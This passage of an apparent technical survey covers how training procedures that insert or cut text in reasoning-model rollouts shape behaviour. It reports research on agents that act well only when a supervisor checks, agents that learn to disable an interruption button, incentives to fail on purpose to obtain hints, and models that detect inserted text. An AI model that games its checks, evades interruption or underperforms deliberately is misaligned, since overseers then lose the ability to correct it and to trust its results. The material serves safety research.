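| First cut | 24 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Second cut | 30 | 1 | +0.65 |
| Third cut | 30 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| Fourth cut | 36 | 0 | −0.35 |
| The model's own end | 30 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The complete solution is correct but has a negative advantage, because the model could have answered earlier. All five responses contain the thinking before the first cut, so their advantages cancel there if we ignore GRPO's division by length. Four responses contain the thinking between the first and second cuts, and their advantages add up to +0.35. For the thinking between the second and third cuts, the advantages add up to −0.30. The update therefore reinforces the thinking that made the first correct answer possible and discourages what came after it.

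Dai and colleagues' algorithm includes the inserted sentence and end marker in the response, and their formula applies the advantage to every response token. They do not mention masking the inserted text. If the code follows the formula, the inserted text at the second cut gets an advantage of +0.65, and the model learns to write "Time is limited" as well as to stop. If the inserted text were masked, the only end marker to receive gradient would be the one the model wrote itself in the complete solution, and the update would make that marker less likely. The model could then learn to stop early only indirectly, as further thinking became less likely.

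On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over four mathematics tests and GPQA was as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 8,293 |
| GRPO | 82.3% | 8,150 |
| Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 82.6% | 4,914 |
| S-GRPO | 84.3% | 4,922 |
| S-GRPO, every correct answer earns 1 | 83.0% | 8,179 |
| S-GRPO, only the shortest correct answer earns 1 | 81.7% | 4,390 |

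The length penalty shortened responses just as much, but S-GRPO was more accurate. On the three other models, S-GRPO scored 1.3 to 3.8 points higher than the penalty. Its gains over the untrained models are less informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, improved from 70.0% to 76.1% with S-GRPO, but ordinary GRPO reached 76.0% without shortening responses.

The fifth row shows that S-GRPO's falling rewards made the model think less, and that forced stops alone did not. Without them, every correct answer earns 1, so a long line of thought still earns full reward. Elastic Reasoning shortened responses without falling rewards, probably because thinking past its limit could never earn a reward.

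### Training the token that prolongs thinking

Unlike these methods, which insert fixed text and train the policy, *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2025) freezes the model and trains only the embedding of a new token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The embedding starts as a copy of the one for "Wait". When the model samples the end marker, the new token replaces it and the model continues. Training allows one replacement per response, and GRPO adjusts the embedding so that the continuations more often end in a correct, properly formatted answer.

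The useful gradient comes from the tokens after the insertion, so it reaches the inserted token's embedding even if a mask excludes that token from the loss. Only this embedding is trained, and it cannot affect tokens before the insertion, so the model cannot learn to anticipate the insertion.

In the results below, a model can be forced to continue thinking up to three times. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. All three models are smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and were fine-tuned on its solutions.

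| Model and test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

The learned token helped most where "Wait" already helped. On AIME 2024, it barely helped the Qwen models, perhaps because they already used most of their token budget on such hard problems.

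Ringel and colleagues also found that automatic grading could exaggerate the effect. The 1.5B model gained 14.8 points on GSM8K when graded by a script that accepted only correctly formatted answers, but 5.6 points when a second model checked the answers the script could not parse. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from better formatting, which the training reward had encouraged. The remaining gain came with longer reasoning, and the model often began to check its work right after the inserted token.

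### Forcing the choice between thinking and answering

A model can also skip thinking by writing the end marker as its first token. Reasoning models almost never do this unprompted, so ordinary reinforcement learning has almost no such responses to learn from. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) forces the end marker as the first token in half of the 16 rollouts for each problem. In the other half, it forces a word that starts the thinking, such as "Alright". The old policy samples the remaining tokens.

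The advantage is the score minus the original model's average score on the problem, plus a bonus of 0.05 for not thinking. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time with thinking and 87% without, the bonus is large enough to favor skipping the thinking. If it solves the problem only 80% of the time without thinking, it should continue to think.

Because the procedure chooses each first token half the time, the importance ratio divides by 0.5:

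$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad \mu(y_1\mid x)=0.5$$

Here y is the whole response and y₁ is its forced first token. The later tokens come from the old policy, so at the first update ρ is the model's probability for the first token divided by 0.5. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.0001, ρ is 0.0002. A correct answer without thinking then has almost no effect on the update, and clipping removes the effect of a wrong one. Without clipping, the expected push on the end marker is the same as it would be without forcing. It equals 0.5 × (p/0.5) × A = pA, where p is the marker's probability and A is its average advantage. As with the corrected ratio for hints, exact weighting reduces noise in the estimate but cannot strengthen a signal that is close to zero.

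Yet AdaptThink quickly taught DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to skip thinking on many problems. Zhang and colleagues trained the model for 314 steps and selected the checkpoint from step 300, which skipped thinking on 87% of GSM8K problems, 77% of MATH-500 problems and 40% of AIME 2024 problems. The formula does not explain such a fast change, so the code may weight the first token differently. Forcing clearly mattered, because plain GRPO never produced responses without thinking, and its average response on MATH-500 shortened only to about 3,500 tokens, compared with fewer than 2,000 for AdaptThink.

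Across these three tests, the 1.5B model's responses became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. A 7B model's responses became 40% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Both results come from checkpoints chosen for a good balance of accuracy and length, which favours the method. Without the bonus for skipping, the 1.5B model gained 5.5 points and its responses still became a third shorter, so the bonus shortened responses further but lowered accuracy.

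To check whether thinking had moved into the answers, Zhang and colleagues also searched for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Among the 7B model's responses without thinking, the share containing such words rose from 0.9% to 4.2%, and the average length rose from 341 to 426 tokens. The 1.5B model's share stayed at about 8%. By this measure, little thinking had moved into the answers, though a keyword search misses reasoning that does not use these words.

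*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Root-token Policy Optimization (RPO), which trains only on the forced choice of whether to think. The model first learns both kinds of response by fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. Responses with thinking start with a line break, and those without start with a double line break. RPO then forces each choice in eight of 16 rollouts and masks every later token from the loss. The objective has no importance ratio, so the forced token gets its full advantage as its weight, however unlikely the model was to choose it. This avoids AdaptThink's vanishing weights, but the update no longer estimates the gradient of the model's own success rate.

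RPO's advantage calculation creates a different problem. Each rollout's reward is the number of correct answers among the eight rollouts that made the same choice on that problem. RPO subtracts the average reward for that choice across the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the problems are easy, with seven of eight rollouts correct without thinking and all eight correct with it. The other half are hard, with one of eight correct without thinking and three with it. The average rewards are 4 without thinking and 5.5 with it, and the standard deviations are 3 and 2.5. Both choices then get an advantage of +1 on easy problems and −1 on hard ones, even though thinking triples the success rate on the hard problems. When both choices get the same negative advantage, the less likely one becomes even less likely, so the update strengthens the model's existing preference.

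Kim and colleagues multiply every no-thinking reward by 1.0625 to give a small bonus for skipping thinking. The division also cancels this bonus, because the multiplication scales the average and the standard deviation by the same factor.

The table shows how often each model chose to think before and after RPO.

| Model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
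|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8% | 31.8% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.8% | 20.5% | 68.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 25.0% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Exaone4-1.2B | 40.9% | 25.5% | 39.8% | 21.9% |

All four models learned to think less on MATH-500, the easier test. On AIME, the two models that most strongly preferred thinking did it more often after RPO. Exaone, which usually skipped thinking, skipped it more on AIME and ended up thinking less often there than on MATH-500. This fits the calculation, although real batches contain more varied problems and a KL penalty limits how far the preferences can move.

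Kim and colleagues estimate that RPO needs about 2% of AdaptThink's training computation, mostly because it uses 1,000 problems in reinforcement learning instead of 40,000. They estimate that training on every token of RPO's rollouts would still need only about 3.5%. Restricting the gradient to one token has a larger effect on memory, cutting the estimated peak for a 1.5B model from 147 to 41 GiB. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged only 51.3% on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with RPO, compared with 56.5% with AdaptThink and 56.3% for the original model when it always thought. Fine-tuning on the two kinds of response had already lowered the average to 48.0%, and RPO recovered part of the loss.

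## Whether training teaches a model to anticipate edits

An edit changes the score that a model's earlier words lead to. If corrections tend to follow a certain kind of opening, training may make that opening more common because the corrections raise its score. The model then anticipates the edit, in the sense that edits during training have changed what it writes beforehand. Whether this happens depends on how the learning algorithm assigns credit, a question researchers first studied in agents that a supervisor can override.

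### When the executed action is not the chosen one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) uses a modified-action Markov decision process to describe agents whose actions may be changed before they are executed. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and rules for how each action changes the state. The modified version adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent follows policy π. Without interference, this is just π(a | s). For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and P_A includes the edit rule.

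An agent can avoid edits that lower its reward in two ways. It can steer towards states where edits are rarer, for example by finishing its answer before a token limit. Langlois and Everitt call the pressure to learn this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy in the current state so that it does not trigger the edit, for example by no longer sampling a token that an editing rule always replaces. They call the pressure to learn this an adversarial policy incentive.

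One experiment tested four algorithms in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. The environment reverses this choice 10% of the time. In either task, the agent can do the work or exploit a flaw in the reward. The simulated task gives a reward of 0 for the work and 1 for the exploit, and the real task gives 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy on the simulated task. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from these values.

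| Algorithm | Chosen task | Behaviour in simulation | Intended behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Work | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa estimate the value of each action as if the agent's later choices will always take effect. They learn the best policy for a world without a supervisor, and the supervisor catches them every time. Empirical Sarsa uses the actions the environment executed in later steps, so it learns that the real task goes badly and avoids it. This avoidance is a state incentive. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, regardless of what produced it. They find the policy that behaves well only in the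 simulation the supervisor checks.

Indifference to overrides can be useful. Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be modified to be. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the definition as a requirement that an agent trained with interruptions still learn a policy that would be optimal if they never happened again. Q-learning needs enough exploration to meet this requirement.

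*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with neural networks. The agent had to pass through a corridor where an interruption stopped it half the time, unless it first detoured to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, a policy-gradient method like GRPO, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, avoided this only after Leike and colleagues changed its code to update on the action the interruption forced instead of the one the agent had proposed.

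The same indifference is harmful when the agent should avoid having its actions overridden. In another of Langlois and Everitt's environments, a flask of whisky gives a small reward but makes most later actions random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided it.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns on-policy but still ignores overrides. So knowing that GRPO is mostly on-policy is not enough to predict how it responds to edits.

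### What a masked gradient optimises

Suppose that before each token, the edit rule reads the text so far, h_t, and decides with probability e(h_t) to insert a token from some distribution μ. Otherwise the policy samples the token. Let m_t be the loss mask, which is 1 for a sampled token and 0 for an inserted one. The log-probability of the whole edited rollout is

$$\log P_\theta=\sum_t\Big(m_t\big[\log(1-e(h_t))+\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\big]+(1-m_t)\big[\log e(h_t)+\log\mu(y_t\mid h_t)\big]\Big)$$

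The edit rule and μ do not contain the model's parameters θ, so only the terms with π_θ have a gradient. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\Big[r\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

This is the masked policy gradient, so masking gives the correct gradient for reward in the edited process. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, does not change the gradient's expected direction, but clipping and dividing by length and by standard deviation can.

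The formula weights every sampled token by the final reward r, which includes the effect of any later edit. Training therefore rewards sentences that tend to attract helpful corrections and penalizes digressions that tend to end in harmful cuts. Masking the inserted words does not remove this effect. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this is a state incentive. There is no policy incentive, because the rule determines, before the policy samples anything, whether text will be inserted.

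The derivation fails if the rule uses the policy's probabilities as well as the text. The controller in Guided-RLVR does so because it intervenes when the model is uncertain. The edit probability e then depends on θ, and the masked gradient lacks a term for how θ affects e. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a problem of this kind. The agent had three options, worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment mostly executed the ones the policy gave low probability. Evolution strategies learned to put most of the probability on the worst option and averaged +0.55. REINFORCE split it between the two better options and averaged −0.54, the lowest score of the five algorithms. Langlois and Everitt don't explain this behaviour, but the missing term may be part of the reason, because without it REINFORCE does not follow the gradient of its own expected reward.

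### When a sampled stop token becomes "Wait"

The derivation also needs a change if the rule reacts to the token that the policy has just sampled. Budget forcing does this when it replaces the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait". The policy did make a choice at that step, namely to stop, and the rollout continued as it did only because of that choice. The correct gradient therefore includes

$$A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{stop}\mid h_t)$$

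But the finished text contains "Wait" in place of the stop marker. If the code stores only that text and masks "Wait", this term disappears.

To see what happens without it, suppose the policy samples the stop marker 40% of the time at some point in the rollout. The rule replaces the marker with "Wait", and 80% of these rollouts succeed. When the policy continues on its own, 50% succeed. The whole group's success rate is only 30% because many rollouts never reach this point. The table shows how strongly training pushes the marker's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) up or down, without the division by the standard deviation.

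| Rollouts | Share × (success − group average) × effect on the logit | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sampled the stop marker | 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.6 | +0.120 |
| Policy continued | 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3) × (−0.4) | −0.048 |
| Total | | +0.072 |

The correct update makes the stop marker more likely. If the code drops the sampled marker, only the second row remains, and the update makes the marker less likely. The direction of this truncated update depends on whether the rollouts that continued beat the group average. If the group average were 60%, the truncated update would be +0.024. The correct total is +0.072 with either group average, because the average cancels between the two rows.

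Even the correct gradient may teach the model to stop early and rely on the rule to prolong its thinking. During training, trying to stop is not penalized because "Wait" always follows, but in ordinary use the marker ends the thinking. Dropping the term does not reliably prevent the model from learning this, since the resulting error can push the model toward or away from stopping early.

A cleaner implementation records the stop marker as the policy's action and treats "Wait" as the environment's reply, like the output of a tool, so the marker receives gradient and "Wait" does not. The code must still compute the probabilities of later tokens from the text the model read, which contains "Wait" instead of the marker. Langlois and Everitt point out that developers can recast a modification as a state transition only if it depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state. Replacing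 a stop marker meets this condition, but modifications by a supervisor that inspects the policy's behaviour elsewhere do not.

Dropping the policy's proposal is harmless if the override would have happened whatever the policy proposed. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, train simulated drones with PPO and schedule each takeover by a supervisor at the start of the flight. The policy keeps proposing turns during the takeover, and the mask removes their advantages. For a standard policy, these proposals affect nothing, so their expected contribution to the gradient is zero. (Three of the designs also feed the last proposal back to the policy as an input, so for them the mask may remove a small real effect.)

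Masking did not fully prepare the standard policy to take back control. The three designs also receive a flag marking overridden steps, and the best of them had 74% fewer collisions after takeovers than a standard policy trained with the same mask and interruptions.

### Two openings and two kinds of edit

A model can start a problem with opening A or opening B. The edit rule changes half of the rollouts that start with A and none that start with B. The table gives success rates for a harmful edit, such as a cut at a bad moment, and for a helpful one, such as a correction.

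| | A without an edit | A with an edit | A on average in training | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful edit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Helpful edit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

With the harmful edit, training favours B because its average reward is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A. Without edits, A is better by 20 percentage points. If the model starts by using both openings equally and ends up using only B, its training reward rises from 0.65 to 0.7, but its success rate in ordinary use falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The model has learned to avoid a good method because the edit rule tended to spoil it. This happens whenever the rule edits more than a third of the rollouts that start with A.

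With the helpful edit, training favours A because its average reward is 0.55, compared with 0.4 for the alternative. The training reward rises from 0.475 to 0.55, but success in ordinary use falls from 0.3 to 0.2 because the model comes to depend on a correction that it gets only in training. Training favours A whenever the edit rate is above 2/7, or about 29%. Masking the inserted text prevents neither result, because both come from the correct gradient for the edited process.

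Discarding the edited rollouts would fix both examples, because training would then compare 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.2 with 0.4. This works here because the rule picks rollouts at random. If the rule corrects only rollouts that contain an error, the unedited ones are those that went well, and A will look better than it is.

These examples are arithmetic, not experiments, but they indicate which methods carry the risk. *MInTRL* and *Rollout-Time Intervention* insert a correction after a faulty step, so a careless start can lead to a correction. The incentive to start carelessly is weak if careful starts usually succeed, and strongest on the hardest problems, where careful attempts nearly always fail and the correction supplies what the model lacks. *MInTRL* corrects rollouts only early in training, which gives the model time to unlearn such a habit.

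### Prefixes and help after failure

A model cannot learn to influence whether the procedure inserts a prefix at the start of a rollout, because at that point the model has not written any tokens that could receive credit or blame. In the derivation, the edit probability depends only on the problem. The model can still come to rely on prefixes, as the small example from Agrawal and colleagues shows.

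Help after a failed group, as in NuRL and Guide-GRPO, looks more dangerous because it seems to reward failing. Let p be the success rate without a hint and q the rate with one, and suppose that eight hinted attempts follow eight failures. The expected number of correct answers over both rounds is

$$8p+8q\,(1-p)^8$$

With q = 0.5, a model that never succeeds without hints gets 4 correct answers. One that succeeds 10% of the time gets only 2.5, because a single success usually cancels the hints. The model must succeed about 50% of the time without hints to get back to 4. An algorithm that scored policies by this total, as evolution strategies would, could therefore train the model to fail on purpose.

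GRPO computes each attempt's advantage from its own score and its group's average, so rewards from the hinted round are not credited to the failed attempts that triggered the hints. The eight failures get zero advantage if they form their own group, and negative advantages if they are pooled with successful hinted attempts. The update reinforces no failed attempt in either case, so help after failure gives the model no direct incentive to fail. Developers could reintroduce that incentive if they chose checkpoints by total training reward, including reward from hinted attempts.

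Training can favour failing on purpose if the failed attempt and the hinted one belong to the same rollout and share a final score, because the words of the failed attempt then receive credit for the later success. Failing on purpose still has no advantage if a hint follows every failure. If p is the chance of succeeding without a hint and q is the chance of succeeding with one, a real attempt leads to success with probability p + (1 − p)q, which is never less than q. Failing on purpose can have an advantage if the procedure misses some failures. Suppose a real attempt succeeds 60% of the time and its errors look plausible enough to escape notice, while an obviously broken attempt always brings a hint that leads to success 90% of the time. Training then favours the broken attempt because it leads to success more often.

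### A token limit that persists after training

A fixed token limit is an edit that the model can avoid by finishing early. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) studied what such a limit teaches. In its main experiments, the procedure ends a rollout at the limit without inserting any text, and scores it 0 if it contains no final answer. The cut depends only on the length of the text so far, so the derivation applies, and when a long rollout runs out of space before answering, the score of 0 counts against every token in it.

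They trained three models with GRPO on competition mathematics, with response-length limits below what the models usually need. They then tested them on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with much larger limits. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points relative to the untrained model at the same test limit, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give the average response length in tokens at the largest test limit, which was 64,000 for Qwen and 16,000 for the others.

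| Model | Training limit | Change at the training limit | Change at the largest limit | Length before training | Length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27,320 | 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,320 | 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
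| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

The reversal appeared in all 18 runs, both at the final checkpoint and at the one with the best validation score. After training with a 4,000-token limit, Qwen's accuracy levelled off at 48%, while the untrained model's kept rising and reached 78%. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. It also appeared when they trained on varied generated puzzles instead of mathematics, with Qwen gaining 31.1 points at 4,000 tokens and losing 25.0 at 64,000.

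The gains at the 4,000-token training limit arise partly because the untrained models rarely finish in time. Untrained Qwen never completed an AIME response within the limit. When Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted the end-of-thinking marker and a cue for the answer, its AIME accuracy rose from 0.6% to 9.4%. On GPQA, the same intervention raised accuracy from 4.0% to 60.3%, close to the trained model's 67.2%. Answering in time therefore accounts for most of the gain from training on GPQA, but less than half of the gain on AIME.

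The losses at large limits were smaller outside mathematics. The Qwen model with an 8,000-token training limit scored 2.2 points below the untrained model on GPQA, with responses less than half as long, and 1.0 point below it on LiveCodeBench, with responses less than a quarter as long. Nemotron gained 1.0 to 4.0 points on GPQA. The learned habit mostly saves computation on tasks where long thinking adds little.

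Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested whether the model had only learned to stop too soon. They took responses from the Qwen model trained with the 4,000-token limit, removed the end marker and the answer, and added "Wait" up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself. The test is limited because adding "Wait" lengthened the AIME responses by only about 2,600 tokens, leaving them far shorter than the untrained model's 27,000. It remains unclear how the model would perform if it reasoned for that long.

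### How the treatment of cut rollouts changes the result

Zavidnyi and colleagues then varied one element at a time in the training of Qwen with an 8,000-token limit. The table shows accuracy on AIME, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
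| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Cut rollouts masked from the loss | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Penalty for approaching the limit | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forced answer after a cut | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Loss divided by a fixed length | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Strong KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Imitation of naturally short solutions | 7.8% | 83.0% |
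| Imitation of cut solutions with forced answers | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Each variant was trained only once, and with 60 test problems, most scores are uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The small differences from standard GRPO may well be noise, but the large ones are probably real.

The effect was weaker when fewer rollouts hit the limit. The untrained model exceeds 8,000 tokens on 24% of GSM8K problems, 79% of problems in the standard training set and 99% of those in the harder set. A penalty that grows over the last 512 tokens before the limit gives the model a further reason to finish early, and accuracy at 64,000 tokens was lower with this penalty than with standard GRPO. Dividing the loss by a fixed length removes GRPO's tendency to weight short correct answers more heavily. This change made almost no difference, so the tendency is not the main cause. The strong KL penalty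 preserved much of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens but lost almost half of the gain at 8,000.

Masking the cut rollouts had little effect, although it removes the direct penalty for long thinking. Only rollouts that finished within 8,000 tokens remain in the loss, so training still has no examples of successful long thinking to reinforce.

### Why forced answers had opposite effects

The forced-answer variant closes the thinking of a cut rollout, inserts the start of an answer and gives the model up to 120 more tokens. This almost eliminated the loss at 64,000 tokens. The largest loss in the table came from imitating solutions that Zavidnyi and colleagues had cut and completed in nearly the same way.

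The reinforcement-learning result follows from the scores. Suppose that six of eight rollouts reach the limit, and that one of the two that finish is correct. Without forced answers, all six long rollouts count as failures, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. If forcing an answer makes three of the six long rollouts correct, half of the group succeeds, and each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages then sum to zero within both the long and the short rollouts, so the update no longer favours finishing early.

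Training also no longer teaches the model to finish, because the procedure does that for it. This explains why accuracy at 8,000 tokens stayed at the untrained level. The test used ordinary decoding, which never forces an answer, and counted unfinished responses as wrong. The model may have become better at answering from unfinished thinking, as Xu and colleagues' model did when they tested it with forced stops, but these scores would not show that improvement. If it did improve in this way, the low score at 8,000 tokens means that it depends on a helpful edit.

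For the imitation experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues took rollouts longer than 4,000 tokens, cut the thinking at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept only the rollouts with correct answers. Imitating these lowered the model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens to 40.4%. In the comparison experiment, the model imitated its own correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, which left accuracy at 83.0%. Both sets contain short, correct solutions, so brevity alone cannot explain the difference. In the cut solutions, the thinking stops wherever it reaches the limit, and a correct answer always follows.

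Zavidnyi and colleagues do not say whether the inserted end marker and answer cue received gradient in either experiment. If imitation covered the whole solution, as it usually does, it raised the probability of an end marker in the middle of a thought, always with a weight of +1. In the reinforcement-learning variant, unmasked markers would have received weights that roughly cancel, +1 after three of the long rollouts and −1 after the other three. The two results are therefore compatible even if both experiments trained on the inserted tokens. Selection may also matter, because the imitated set leaves out every case in which answering at the limit produced an error. Repeating the imitation experiment with the marker and cue masked would show how much of the damage comes from learning to write them.

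### Whether the model represents the limit

Zavidnyi and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their measurements whether a model represents the limit explicitly. Training may simply have made responses shorter overall, because the successful examples were short. Both count as anticipation in the sense used here, since earlier cuts change what the model writes before it reaches the limit. Under a new limit, however, a model that kept track of its remaining tokens could adjust, whereas one that had only learned to be brief would write short responses regardless.

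Several results fit a general shift in response length better than anticipation of the limit. Doubling Qwen's training limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens lengthened its AIME responses by only a quarter. After training with a limit of 1,000 tokens, 63% of Gemma's AIME responses and 44% of Nemotron's were still unfinished at that point. A model that counted its tokens well should have finished sooner. However, the average lengths for these two models are close to their training limits, at about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

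Stating the limit in words did not produce accurate control either. In a separate run, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen with a sentence at the start of its thinking that gave a 4,000-token budget. When they later allowed 64,000 tokens, including the sentence reduced the model's average length from 5,600 tokens to 2,500 and its accuracy from 52.2% to 38.3%. The model had learned to associate the sentence with brevity, but on average it used far fewer tokens than the stated budget.

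## Whether a model notices inserted text and can be trained to override it

Anticipation concerns what a model writes before an edit. After the edit, the model may be able to tell the inserted words from its own, an ability called prefill awareness. It may also override misleading words and continue correctly. The model may do either because of what the insertion implies about training. For example, it may ignore a hint because it recognises the hint as part of a training procedure.

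Each ability needs separate evidence. A test of prefill awareness must include untouched text, because a model that labelled all text as inserted would catch every insertion. A test of override needs only to compare final answers with and without the misleading text. A test of the third ability must show that recognition causes the change in behaviour. The same words should have a different effect when the model classifies them as inserted by a training procedure.

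### Asking a model which words are its own

A model may reject a harmful or false insertion because of its content, without detecting that someone else wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues therefore used harmless preferences in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 1,527 questions such as "Tea or coffee?", asked each in seven phrasings, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way every time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions.

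They then inserted text that favoured one of the two options: an unfinished line of thought, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete answer from an earlier turn. After the model responded, they asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own. When the insertion went against Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model reported it in 9% of cases for earlier answers and 35% for thinking, with answer openings in between. When nothing had been inserted, it never denied that the text was its own.

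These rates probably understate what the model can do, because it had to answer immediately. In a comparison of question wordings, letting the model reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on inserted and on untouched text) from 72% to 96% for inserted thinking. The model was less accurate with a question that didn't mention insertion than with the standard question.

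Style was the main cue for the Claude models. When other models reworded the insertions without changing the argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect them rose almost fivefold. Rewording had no such effect on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Formatting also mattered. Outside testers cannot write into the hidden thinking of closed models, so Wang and colleagues put the inserted thinking in the visible response, behind a tag. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such text, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time, mostly the tag, which it rarely writes for casual questions. Some of the detection may therefore depend on the test's format, and inserting text into a model's real thinking would not provide this cue.

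A second experiment tested 14 models on existing conversations in which single assistant turns had been replaced. The models estimated how likely it was that a turn had been tampered with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen replaced turn a higher probability than a randomly chosen original turn 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. All the models saw the same conversations from public datasets, so they generally hadn't written the original turns either. The score therefore measures how well a model spots a turn that does not fit, which is easier to explain than an ability to tell which turns it wrote itself.

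When told only to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned the replaced turn, and the other models never did. A model's ability to detect a replaced turn when asked is therefore weak evidence that it would mention one during training, where nobody asks.

Longer transcripts gave inconsistent results. On programming transcripts, Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful attempts. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags, and removing them changed how often models disowned the text.

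### Signals inside the model

A model can also respond to foreign text without reporting it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested for this by measuring the entropy of models' predictions. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers as if they were its own turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This cannot be explained by one model writing more predictable text, because the other models would then have had lower entropy on that model's answers than on their own.

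The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. It also grew during training. In OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage, the base model showed no difference between its own text and other models' text. Supervised fine-tuning produced a difference only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards widened it further. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training used fixed data, so a model can develop this sensitivity without training on its own samples.

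When a method inserts an opening, the model therefore continues it differently than it would continue its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that giving a model a good line of reasoning puts it in an unfamiliar state. The mismatch should be smaller for PrefixRL's usual openings, which come from the starting model, than for openings from human solutions, although they did not test this.

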